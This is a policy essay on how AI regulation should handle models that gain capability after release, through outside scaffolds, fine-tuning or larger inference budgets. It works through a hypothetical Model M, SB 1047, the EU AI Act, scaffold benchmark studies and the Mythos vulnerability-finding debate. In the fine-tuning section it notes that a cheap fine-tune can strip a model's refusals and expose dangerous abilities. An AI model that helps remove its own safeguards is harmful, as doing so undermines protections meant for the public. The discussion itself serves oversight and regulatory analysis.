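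The bill required much less of developers once other people controlled a derivative. A developer had to be able to shut down only the derivatives it controlled, and had to report safety incidents only for its own model and those derivatives. The bill also excluded harm from software combined with a model if the model had not materially contributed to the harm, as SB 53 did a year later. But it voided contract terms that passed a developer's liability to customers.

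Read literally, the definition of a fine-tuned derivative included only fine-tunes that cost more than $10 million, which would leave out most of them. This looks like a drafting error, and a court might have avoided it by treating a fine-tuned copy inside an ordinary product as a copy "combined with other software". In any case, the developer's testing procedure had to address fine-tuning, whatever it cost.

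SB 1047 would have required developers to plan for scaffolds, but scaffolds would not have changed anyone's regulatory status. Compute and cost alone would have determined whether a model was covered, and writing a framework would not have made someone a developer. M would have been outside the bill at 8×10^24 operations, however easy it was to improve. Newsom raised a similar problem in his veto message, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

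### Regulating the company instead of the model

Another way to avoid classifying models one by one is to regulate the companies that build them, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The stricter rules would apply based on a company's characteristics, such as how much it spends on AI research, rather than the compute used to train a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is becoming a less reliable sign of what a model can do. They also think many of the risks come from a company's activities as a whole, including what it does with unreleased models.

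If M's developer were covered by such a law, the move from 60 to 74 would not affect its legal category. The company would already have to manage the risks of everything it offered, and it would consider the new framework at its next review. It would not need to predict every improvement before release, because its duties would continue for as long as it was covered.

Parts of this already exist. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover many models together, and in the same policy the company suggests that a developer could submit one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, calls for legislation to include embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators can look at any of a company's models, regardless of legal category.

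The main objection is that outsiders can make a small company's model dangerous after its release. If M's developer spends too little to be covered, nobody has the stricter duties before or after the framework appears. A pure compute rule leaves the same gap. Supporters can reply that the biggest spenders usually reach a new capability first, so rules for them give everyone else some warning. That is probably true of the most advanced capabilities, but it is less reassuring when a free framework improves many models at once, including those from small companies.

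A company rule also requires some decisions about individual models. A large developer may offer dozens, from small translation models to its most advanced agent, and giving them all the same tests would be wasteful. Somebody has to decide which ones need close attention, and that decision depends partly on the likely effect of outside scaffolds. A mistake would mean too little testing of one model, but the rules would still cover the developer.

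### Which improvements are foreseeable

If a law required developers to count foreseeable improvements, its effect would depend heavily on how specific the foresight had to be. Hardly any developer could foresee that a particular group would publish a particular framework three months after release, so a test that required this much detail would excuse nearly all of them. A test that asked only whether a developer could foresee somebody publishing a better framework at some point would excuse almost none, since almost every developer could foresee that.

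A more workable test is whether a competent tester could have reached a similar score with the methods known at release. These would include frameworks already used with similar models, as well as longer runs and more attempts, which require money rather than new ideas. For an open-weight model, they would also include fine-tuning to remove safeguards, which is cheap and well understood. A developer that offered the same model only as a hosted service, with no fine-tuning, could leave out that method. Two models with identical weights might therefore have a different regulatory status because their developers released them in different ways.

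The test would exclude new methods, which are much harder to forecast. Developers are cautious about such forecasts. When Anthropic dropped its fixed testing formula in 2024, it said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large a buffer to leave. Models can stay in use for years, so a developer asked to allow for every later invention would largely be guessing.

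Hindsight is a further problem. After a serious attack, the framework behind it will look obvious, and officials may conclude that the developer should have expected it. Good test records would help, because a regulator could check what the developer had tried and compare it with what other testers were doing at the time. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep their test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

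Even careful developers will fail to foresee some improvements. If the law ignored these, M could become as dangerous as any model in the stricter category and keep its ordinary status. If the law applied the duties retrospectively, it would punish developers who had tested well and give them less reason to test well next time. It is fairer to judge whether the developer broke the law by what it could have found out before release, and to base M's status from now on on what M can do now. Assessment in advance can reduce the number of later status changes, but lawmakers would still need something like the EU's power of designation for the rest.

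### Model M under both assumptions

Suppose a law used the line of 70 and counted any score that a competent tester could have reached at release.

In one version of the case, the new framework was foreseeable because similar agent frameworks were already popular with rival models. M's developer nevertheless tested it with a simple scaffold and got a score of 60. A regulator repeats the test with one of the older frameworks and gets 72. M therefore belonged in the stricter category from the start, regardless of the 74 it later scored with the new framework. The developer has been in breach since release because its own testing was inadequate.

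In the other version, the developer tried the best frameworks then available, gave its engineers several weeks, and never got M above 65. The outside group then invented a new way for a model to check and repair its own plans, which raised M to 74. The developer classified M correctly at release and did nothing wrong. M should still move into the stricter category once a sound test confirms the score, and the new duties should start on the day the developer is told. If M's weights are public, reclassification will come too late for the copies already downloaded.

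## How much outside scaffolds and fine-tunes raise capability

Model M's score rose from 60 to 74 after an outside group published its framework. If careful testing at release would rarely miss a gain that large, a developer's status can safely stay where the testing put it. But if such gains often come without warning, many models will soon be in the wrong category. The four views rest partly on guesses about how often testing misses such gains, and researchers have now run enough experiments to improve on those guesses.

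### Turning a gain into training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure the gains from tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. Points gained on different tests are hard to compare, so they converted each gain into training compute. Suppose a model trained with C operations reaches a certain score after an improvement. They estimated C′, the training compute that an unimproved model of the same kind would have needed to reach that score. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain.

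One of Davidson and colleagues' examples is Toolformer, a version of the small open model GPT-J fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. GPT-J took about 1.5×10^22 FLOP to train. With the tools, it beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1×10^23 FLOP to train, about 21 times as much, so they recorded a gain of more than 20. The gain was more than 7 on general question answering, and there was no significant improvement on translation, although the model had a translation tool. The fine-tuning used about 10^19 FLOP, roughly 0.1% of the original training compute.

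They also estimated the gain from LATS, a scaffold that explores a branching set of possible actions and goes back when one fails. On a programming test, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with a simple prompt. GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. But LATS called the model about 80 times for each problem.

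Most of the convertible gains were above 5, and some were above 20. The one-off compute required was typically less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. Running the model afterwards took between the same compute as before and about 200 times as much. The highest figure was for a method that generated 100 answers and had a second model rate each one.

Taken at face value, these figures seriously undermine compute thresholds. M took 8×10^24 FLOP to train. With a gain of 5, it would do as well on that test as a model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP, which is four times the EU's threshold. A gain of only 1.25 would be enough for it to match a model at the threshold.

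These estimates have several limitations. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had chosen the tests, probably ones that suited their methods. When Davidson and colleagues used data from newer models to recalculate the gain from asking a model to reason step by step, it was much smaller. Most of the improvements were also narrow, whereas extra training makes a model better at nearly everything. For agents, the gains often can't be converted into an equivalent amount of extra training, because no model of any size can do the task without a scaffold. Nobody knew how the gains combined, though Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns.

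The figures are also out of date. Developers now train models before release to reason step by step and use tools, so current models already have many of these gains before outsiders modify them.

### Different scaffolds around the same model

Public leaderboards suggest that scaffolds still matter a lot. *SWE-bench Verified* is a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a fault in real software. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analysed the SWE-bench leaderboard and found that the best and worst scaffolds for the same model were typically 15.6 points apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 tasks, depending on the scaffold.

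However, the same analysis found five cases where someone had submitted the same scaffold and model more than once, and those results typically differed by 5.4 points. In the most extreme case, three submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, presumably because the scaffold had changed between dates. Leaderboards also don't hold running budgets fixed. They can show that builders using the same model got very different results, but not how much of the difference came from better design.

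In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent). The first two are commercial-grade products with long instructions and special tools for searching and editing files. The third is close to a bare loop, with a command line as its only tool. To deal with this problem, they repeated their runs. If changing the scaffold altered a model's score no more than rerunning the same model in the same scaffold, they could not attribute the difference to the scaffold.

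The table gives some of their results on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Where a cell has several numbers, they come from repeated runs.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Average cost of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 | $0.39 to $0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 0.31 to 0.41 yuan |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 0.52 to 2.09 yuan |
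| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 of 43, 20 | 17, 18 | 17, 14 of 44 | No list price (run locally) |

No scaffold was best for every model. Changing the scaffold typically altered the result on 13% of these tasks, and so did rerunning the same model with the same scaffold. Changing the model altered 26%. Four of the models also ran on a larger set of about 445 tasks, where eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, even though Claude Code sends the model about 20 times as much fixed text at every step.

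Two results with OpenCode were exceptions. On the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, a gain as large as M's. On the larger set with Qwen3.8-27B, it scored 8 to 9 points lower than both other scaffolds, probably because the model's replies sometimes reached a length limit and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue.

This is the best evidence that an ordinary change of scaffold does little for a current model, but it is a limited guide to law. All three scaffolds were good products from the same period, and the main tests covered software repair. A developer's status would depend on the best scaffold that anyone builds, and a small average difference among three popular ones does not rule out a rare fourth that does much better.

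METR, a research group that tests what AI agents can do, reached a similar result with longer tasks (METR 2026). It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. METR usually uses two scaffolds: ReAct, a simple loop, and Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step. Critics had suspected that the companies' own products would do much better than these scaffolds.

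METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, allowing 8 million tokens per attempt, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5, allowing 16 million. When it recalculated the comparisons on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, no better than chance, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

The finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a moderate one. METR's researcher thought small changes to the two products might help, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better, though probably not by more than a factor of two in time horizon. A doubling would be a substantial change under a legal threshold set in hours. Users also normally supervise these products, while the agents in METR's tests had no human to ask.

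In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), Vats and Golev ran two models (Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5) on 50 command-line tasks in three open scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK). The same model's scores differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times.

### When a change of scaffold makes a big difference

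Some controlled experiments did find large gains. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested two versions of a scaffold that handled a model's limited working memory differently. The standard version kept adding to the record of the job and stopped when the record no longer fitted. The improved version shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the model kept repeating itself. With working memory limited to 20,480 tokens, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 43 of 169 software tasks (25%) in the standard version and 72 (43%) in the improved one, with no change to its weights.

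When Lewis gave the same model a limit of 262,144 tokens, the two versions had similar results on those tasks, so the scaffold had mostly made up for the small limit. That helps people who run a model on modest equipment, but a developer who had tested with the full limit would have found nearly all of that performance before release.

Liu and Han describe an even clearer example from another team's study of five scaffolds. One scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. A regulator who saw only those two scores might credit the gain to a major technical advance rather than to the more complete connection.

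Gains can also come from running a model in a scaffold that suits it. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in the framework of its developer, Anthropic, than in the benchmark's general one, and the open model GLM-4.6 did 10.6% better in Anthropic's framework too. The comparison used only ten scenarios, and METR found no such advantage for Claude Code with the same Claude model, so the result needs to be replicated. Still, it suggests that an open model could gain capability after release if its developer tested it in a general framework and customers run it in one that happens to suit it better.

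In these cases, the big improvements mostly start from a poor or unsuitable setup, so much of the apparent gain after release may reflect inadequate testing at release. This supports the view that developers should test with good scaffolds before release. Sudden jumps in capability are also less likely, though still possible, for models whose developers have done so.

The best evidence on change over time also suggests that scaffold updates add little capability. Liu and Han cite work by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who tested 35 successive releases of one scaffold with a fixed model. The score did not rise significantly, while token use nearly doubled. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks when it ran in a year-old version of Claude Code, so a year of intensive commercial work on that scaffold had apparently added almost nothing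 to the score.

### Whether the order of models changes

The EU compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a regulator there needs to know whether a scaffold can make a model outperform its rivals. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that a new scaffold changes scores but roughly preserves the order of models. It also argues that a scaffold can rarely make a weak model outperform a much stronger one on a hard enough test. If that is right, outside scaffolds will seldom move a model like M into the EU's stricter category.

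How much a scaffold raises capability seems to depend on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar the rankings of the same models were under different scaffolds, with higher numbers meaning closer agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce scientific results from published code, but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, where they carry out tasks on websites. The second figure is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.58. Still, a regulator who compared models on a web-browsing test might get a different ranking with each scaffold.

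A model can also get the same total score with two scaffolds while solving different tasks with each. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on CORE-Bench with each of two scaffolds, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Liu and Han's repeated runs suggest that some of this difference is probably due to chance. But if one of those 12 tasks had been dangerous, the total score would not have shown that the model solved it with only one of the scaffolds.

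### Larger running budgets

Letting a model work for longer produces bigger and more consistent gains than changing its scaffold, at least on some kinds of task. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, reports that raising the limit on the tokens an agent could use from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software tasks by about 25%. On cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon, at 80% reliability, from about 2 hours to about 14.

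The 14-hour estimate is partly an extrapolation, because AISI has said that the longest task in its cybersecurity set takes 12 hours. The direction is still clear enough. In a longer exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model AISI tested could finish with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Almost anyone can afford these budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular in March 2026, reports that an attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and under $60 at most. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a threshold that matters for safety.

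M's score could therefore rise well above 60 without any new framework if its developer had stopped each attempt early to save money. Falling prices have a similar effect, since a budget that only a laboratory could afford at release may be cheap for a hobbyist two years later. This kind of gain is fairly predictable, because a developer can test at several budgets and, if the score is still rising at the highest one, treat that score as a lower bound.

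The pattern does not hold on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra running time helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. It also found that newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones, so a regulator could not assume that the gain measured on last year's model applies to this year's.

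### Equal budgets

A scaffold that runs ten copies of a model uses more computation than one that runs a single copy, so it may score higher only because of the extra computation. Researchers can test this by giving both the same computing budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents, using models from three families, on questions that require linking several facts. When both had the same number of tokens for thinking, the single agents matched or beat the teams.

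*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reported a similar result for agents that carry out tasks, which improved with tuning but not with dividing the work among several agents. Tuning a single agent raised its success rate by about 10 percentage points, and tuning a three-role team raised it by about 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even with two to three times as much computing, the team only matched the single agent, at 73.9%.

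*PACE* (2026) gives a formula for one reason this happens. Suppose K agents talk for T rounds with a total budget of B tokens. Instructions and repeated messages use up part of the budget, and the agents have to share the rest:

tokens left for each call = (B − total overhead) ÷ (K × T)

As an illustration, a single agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens and an overhead of 8,000 has 92,000 left for reasoning. Three agents that share the same budget, each with that overhead, have 76,000 left between them. If they talk for four rounds, each of their 12 calls gets about 6,300 tokens. The discussion would have to help a lot to make up for such short reasoning.

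Equal-budget tests are a fair way to judge a scaffold's design, but the legal concern is danger to the public. An attacker's scaffold is no less dangerous because it wastes computing, and somebody planning a serious crime has no reason to keep to an equal budget. Regulators can still use these tests to decide where to look. If most of the benefit of elaborate scaffolds comes from extra computing, officials can find that benefit themselves by running a simple scaffold for longer, and they have less need to try every new framework.

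### Gains that belong to the test

Some gains disappear when the test changes. Liu and Han first let their agents use the internet, and in 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the official fix from the software maintainers' website. They discarded those runs and cut off internet access. A researcher who kept the runs could have reported that a web tool greatly improved the models' programming.

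Scaffolds can contain answers too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that other researchers found an official scaffold for τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service, with worked examples that overlapped the test questions for its airline tasks. The paper's own comparison ran GPT-4o on 15 retail tasks with four scaffolds. The choice of scaffold changed the success rate by up to 27 percentage points, a difference of four tasks, each tried once.

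Milder forms of tuning are harder to spot. Lewis fixed the improved scaffold's settings before the main experiment, but had chosen them in earlier work on tasks from the same families of tests. The same settings then helped three other models on the same 169 tasks, so they were not tuned to one model's behavior. They may still help more on that kind of test than on other work.

The number of tasks matters as much as their secrecy. Liu and Han calculated that with 45 tasks, testers would detect a difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, they would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. If M had gone from 60 to 74 on a test of 45 tasks, with one run each, a careful official would need more evidence before changing anyone's status.

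### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning can teach a model new skills, or it can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

Davidson and colleagues report that Google taught its PaLM models new skills by fine-tuning them on a large collection of scientific papers, using about 10% of the original training compute. On two hard sets of mathematical and scientific problems, the smallest fine-tuned version beat an ordinary PaLM model trained with about 67 times as much compute. On easier tests, the gain was equivalent to only about 5 times the training compute. An outsider's modification that used 10% of the original compute would fall well short of the EU's one-third criterion.

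In another case, a team trained a small model to imitate detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The training used about 2.5% of the original compute and brought the small model roughly level with the ChatGPT of the time on a broad range of tests, a gain of about 10. This method needs a better model to learn from, so it can help weaker models catch up but cannot improve the leading model.

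These results come from 2022 and 2023, when the original models had received little of the later training that is now routine. Modern models have already been trained on carefully chosen mathematics and worked explanations, so outsiders would probably gain less by adding more. Outsiders should be able to improve a model more in specialised fields that the developer neglected or deliberately left out, possibly including dangerous ones, but we can't estimate how much from the old results.

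Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other things. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when testers moved them to another. A modifier who reports a large gain on one test may have made the model weaker in most other settings.

Fine-tuning that removes refusals may give users access to dangerous knowledge already in the original weights, without adding any. But a test that counts every refusal as a failure would show a sudden jump in score. Suppose M can complete 70% of a set of dangerous tasks but refuses most of them and scores 10%. A cheap fine-tune that removed the refusals could raise its score to nearly 70%. For open weights, this may be the largest and fastest change after release, though a developer can test for it in advance.

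### Small models and Mythos

The most public argument about scaffolds in 2026 was about security flaws. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it made available only to selected organisations, and reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. A few days later, Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company with its own system for finding such flaws, argued that the system around the model matters more than the model.

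Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave eight small or cheap models the piece of code containing a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, one of Mythos's best-known discoveries. All eight detected the flaw. One uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of the eight identified the full problem in a test on a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD.

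Fort acknowledged that the small models had an easier task than Mythos. Mythos had found the flaw in a large body of code and then written a working attack, whereas the small models received the right function with a description of its context. A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported the flaw in the corrected code. Fort tested six models on that code, three times each, and only one gave the right answer every time. The false alarms limit the other models' usefulness as detectors.

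In *Needles and haystacks* (April 17, 2026), the security company Semgrep tested whether five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, could find the same two flaws, with eight attempts each. None produced a fully correct finding when they had to search the whole file. They did much better when given only the relevant function, and all three leading American models then recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time. Semgrep concluded that AISLE had in effect told its models where to look. But Semgrep used a plain request without a scaffold, so its result doesn't show what the models could have done with a good one.

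In *System Over Model*, Fort replied with a simple scanner. It sends every file in a project to a cheap model, which summarizes the file and then looks for flaws. Further calls to the model try to weed out false alarms. Six models searched the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw three times each and found it in 13 of the 18 runs. On the corrected file, they rightly reported no such flaw in 17 of 18 runs. Fort then scanned about 35,000 files of FreeBSD code, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of the new flaws the scan found. The scan and the other experiments together cost less than $100.

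This is much better evidence for the scaffold, but it still doesn't show that small models matched Mythos. Fort built the scanner after the FreeBSD flaw was public and wrote its instructions for that general type of flaw. The scanner would probably have missed most of the 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used security library. The FreeBSD scan left hundreds of suspected flaws, and Fort reviewed the top 30 to 40 using stronger coding tools. Fort also didn't report how the same small models did on the whole file without the scanner, the comparison that would measure the scaffold's contribution.

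In an outside test, the blogger clearbluejar ran the same scanner with two open models on about 50 files. At first both seemed to miss the flaw, but a second run found it among 30 false alarms. Adding another stage of checking cut the false alarms to 5 and kept the real flaw. The change in scaffold made the same model's output far more usable, though the test covered only one flaw, which was already well known.

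Later claims are harder to interpret. AISLE reported in late summer that it had supplied six of ten pending vulnerability reports for curl, a common tool for transferring data, after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. This compares whole companies, which differ in their models, staff and amount of effort. Firms that use AI for cyber defence have told the FCA that the value they get depends less on the model than on what surrounds it, but this is an opinion about usefulness and does not include a score.

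Which models a legal threshold covers depends heavily on whether its test measures finding flaws or turning them into working attacks. Small models with a scaffold can apparently find some serious flaws in real software, so a threshold based on finding flaws might cover models trained with very little compute. No small model in these experiments turned a flaw into a working attack without help. Fort accepted that Mythos was clearly ahead at that step, although better tools might narrow the gap.

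### A study that would measure gains after release

Most of these studies compare scaffolds that existed at the same time, but lawmakers need to know how much higher the same weights will score a year or two after release than they did in good tests at release, and how often the increase is large. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues called for research on how such gains grow over time, and researchers could now do it fairly cheaply.

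They would begin with perhaps 20 new models from different companies, including several just below a proposed legal threshold. On the day each model was released, an independent team would start trying to get the highest score it could with public methods, in a fixed number of working weeks and with several different budgets for running the model. The team would then keep the exact weights. This is easy for open models, but companies often update or withdraw hosted models, so their developers would have to agree to preserve the weights.

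The team would test the same weights every three months for two years, using the best new public scaffolds. It would also repeat the original test each time to tell real gains from ordinary variation. For open models, it would test the most capable public fine-tunes and report those results separately. The questions would have to stay secret, each field would need several hundred tasks, and some tests would have to cover dangerous abilities.

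The cost is manageable. At AISI's average of $10 for a long attempt, running 400 tasks with five scaffolds and three repeats would cost about $60,000 per model in each round. Eight rounds for 20 models would cost $9.6 million, plus salaries. The regulator could save much of this by using long runs only for tasks that an agent had failed with a smaller budget.

The study should report how many models crossed the line, how quickly, and whether the release-day team had already come close with a larger budget. Models that crossed only because of a new method would be the real test of fixing status at release. The average gain would be the least useful result. If 19 models gained two points and one gained 25, the average would be about three, and a lawmaker who saw only that figure might conclude that it was safe to fix a model's status at release.

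## Whether an improved model is still the same model

A regulator could measure Model M's 14-point gain exactly and still not know whether to attribute it to M. M's weights have not changed since release, so in one sense M has not improved. But its release score of 60 also depended on a scaffold, and nobody objected to calling that M's score. If a score with the developer's scaffold counts as M's, it takes an argument to show that a score with someone else's scaffold does not.

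### Where a model ends and a system begins

The AI Act has separate rules for models and AI systems, but no basic definition of a model. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* describes an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as an AI model with certain further qualities, so this definition relies on a term the Act leaves undefined.

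The gap also exists outside the EU. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of AI models. Many regulators had borrowed definitions from the OECD, which wrote that its definition of a system "intentionally does not address the issue of liability and responsibility". But the AI Act uses similar wording to decide which company owes which duties.

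Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, meaning the exact calculations that turn inputs into outputs. A system is one or more models plus an interface and whatever connects the parts. Under this definition, an adapter (a small set of extra trained weights attached to the original ones) is part of the model, but instructions, settings and searchable databases are not. Agents are systems because their memory, planning software and tools are separate from the weights.

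M is therefore the same model with or without the framework. This test is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how much a change matters, since a tiny adapter changes the model and a framework that adds 14 points does not. Sun and colleagues don't claim to settle when a change is big enough to create a new model. If a technical definition is too narrow for a law's purpose, they would rather lawmakers extend the law explicitly than stretch the word "model". That seems right for scaffolds, because a legislature that wants to cover them can name them.

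Treating the framework as separate from the model also doesn't decide who is responsible for what the two do together. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. They argued that the model was inherently able to write such material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at how they had changed the system's instructions and configured its safety limits. The developers were responsible for getting the model to produce the material regularly, even though it was already able to do so. The case is only a loose guide to M, because it was criminal and the court found that the developers had shaped the app's behaviour on purpose.

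The distinction between models and systems determines which rules each company must follow, but officials can still consider M's performance in an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system. It says the model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when officials designate the model as one with systemic risk, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The EU code of practice likewise has developers consider the software around a model, although its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers models and not systems. Under Recital 97, the rules for a model continue to apply after somebody builds it into a system.

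### One model from training to retirement

In its guidelines, the European Commission takes a broad view of what counts as one model. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities, and includes everything the developer later does to the model, before or after release. The Commission takes this view because developers compress models, merge their weights and train one on another's outputs, which makes it hard to say where one version stops and the next starts. It separately assesses changes made by others, mainly with the one-third criterion.

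Suppose someone fine-tunes M with 4×10^24 FLOP, half of M's original training compute. If M's developer does this, the result is still M, but if an outside firm does it, the firm becomes the provider of a new model, even though the weights could be identical. This rule makes little sense as an account of what a model is, but it assigns duties reasonably well. A developer can't shed its duties by calling each update a new product, and it isn't responsible for a large change it had no part in.

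The same example shows that a model's status can change while it remains the same model. After the developer's own fine-tuning, M's total compute is 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. The law then presumes that M belongs in the stricter category, even though the Commission regards it as the same model throughout. To argue that a stranger's framework shouldn't count, M's developer therefore needs a reason beyond M still being the same model, such as the developer's lack of control over the framework.

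### Comparing behaviour before and after a change

Another approach is to ask whether the model behaves differently. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) examines how to measure whether a modified model has become a new one. The study was part of the work of a pool of outside experts that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre set up in September 2024. The pool's work informed the Commission's guidelines, but the study does not represent the Commission's position.

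Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that there is no objective answer to whether a modified model is still the same model, and mention the Ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every part. The model M is the opposite case, since all its parts are original and only its performance has changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat a change in behaviour as one relevant consideration among several, and propose either measuring it directly or estimating it from facts about the modification.

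One direct measure compares capability profiles. Testers estimate a model's level in four broad areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They do this before and after the modification, take the size of the change in each area and add up the four results:

distance = |change in area 1| + |change in area 2| + |change in area 3| + |change in area 4|

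If a model's levels go from 3, 3, 2 and 4 to 3, 2.5, 2 and 5, the distance is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If a second firm then raises the last level from 5 to 6, the distance from the original becomes 2.5, the sum of the two steps. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this measure partly because it adds up, which would help when firms split a large modification between them. The distances add up only when later changes don't reverse earlier ones. The measure also counts a loss of ability the same as a gain, so a large distance doesn't show that a model has become more dangerous, only that it has changed.

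The other direct measure compares answers to individual questions. It uses CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised to measure how similar two models are. Plain agreement is misleading because accurate models agree often anyway. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. CAPA corrects for this:

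CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

To find the observed agreement on one multiple-choice question, testers multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. They then average this over all the questions. Chance agreement depends on p₁ and p₂, the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If every question has n options, the formula is:

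chance agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) ÷ (n − 1)

A CAPA of 1 means the models always agree with complete certainty, 0 means they agree as much as unrelated models with the same accuracy would, and a negative value means they agree less than that.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right, a fine-tuned version gets 74 right, and both are certain of every answer. Chance agreement is 0.60 × 0.74 + 0.40 × 0.26 ÷ 3, or about 0.479. For the same 14-point gain, CAPA is about 0.62 if the two versions choose the same option on 80 questions, but about 0.04 if they do so on only 50. In the second case, the fine-tuned version agrees with the original hardly more often than chance would predict.

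Pacchiardi and colleagues think capability profiles suit the law better, because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of things they can do. Comparisons of answers to individual questions depend heavily on which tests the regulator chooses, though that sensitivity could help when the concern is a specific danger. A fine-tune that taught a model a few steps in making a pathogen might barely alter its four broad capability levels but greatly change its answers on a biology test. Neither measure was designed to detect a fine-tune that leaves a model's abilities unchanged but makes it more likely to use them for harm. The researchers suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies, but leave this to later work.

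CAPA is also awkward to apply to agents because an agent's task usually has no fixed list of options. Goel and colleagues extended the formula to open answers but did not test the extension.

### Estimating the change from compute and data

Testing every modified model would be expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, which are facts about a modification that might predict how much it changes behaviour. These include its cost, the compute used, the amount and variety of data, and the number of weights changed. Different modifications need different proxies because some, such as storing the weights at lower precision, can change behaviour without any training data.

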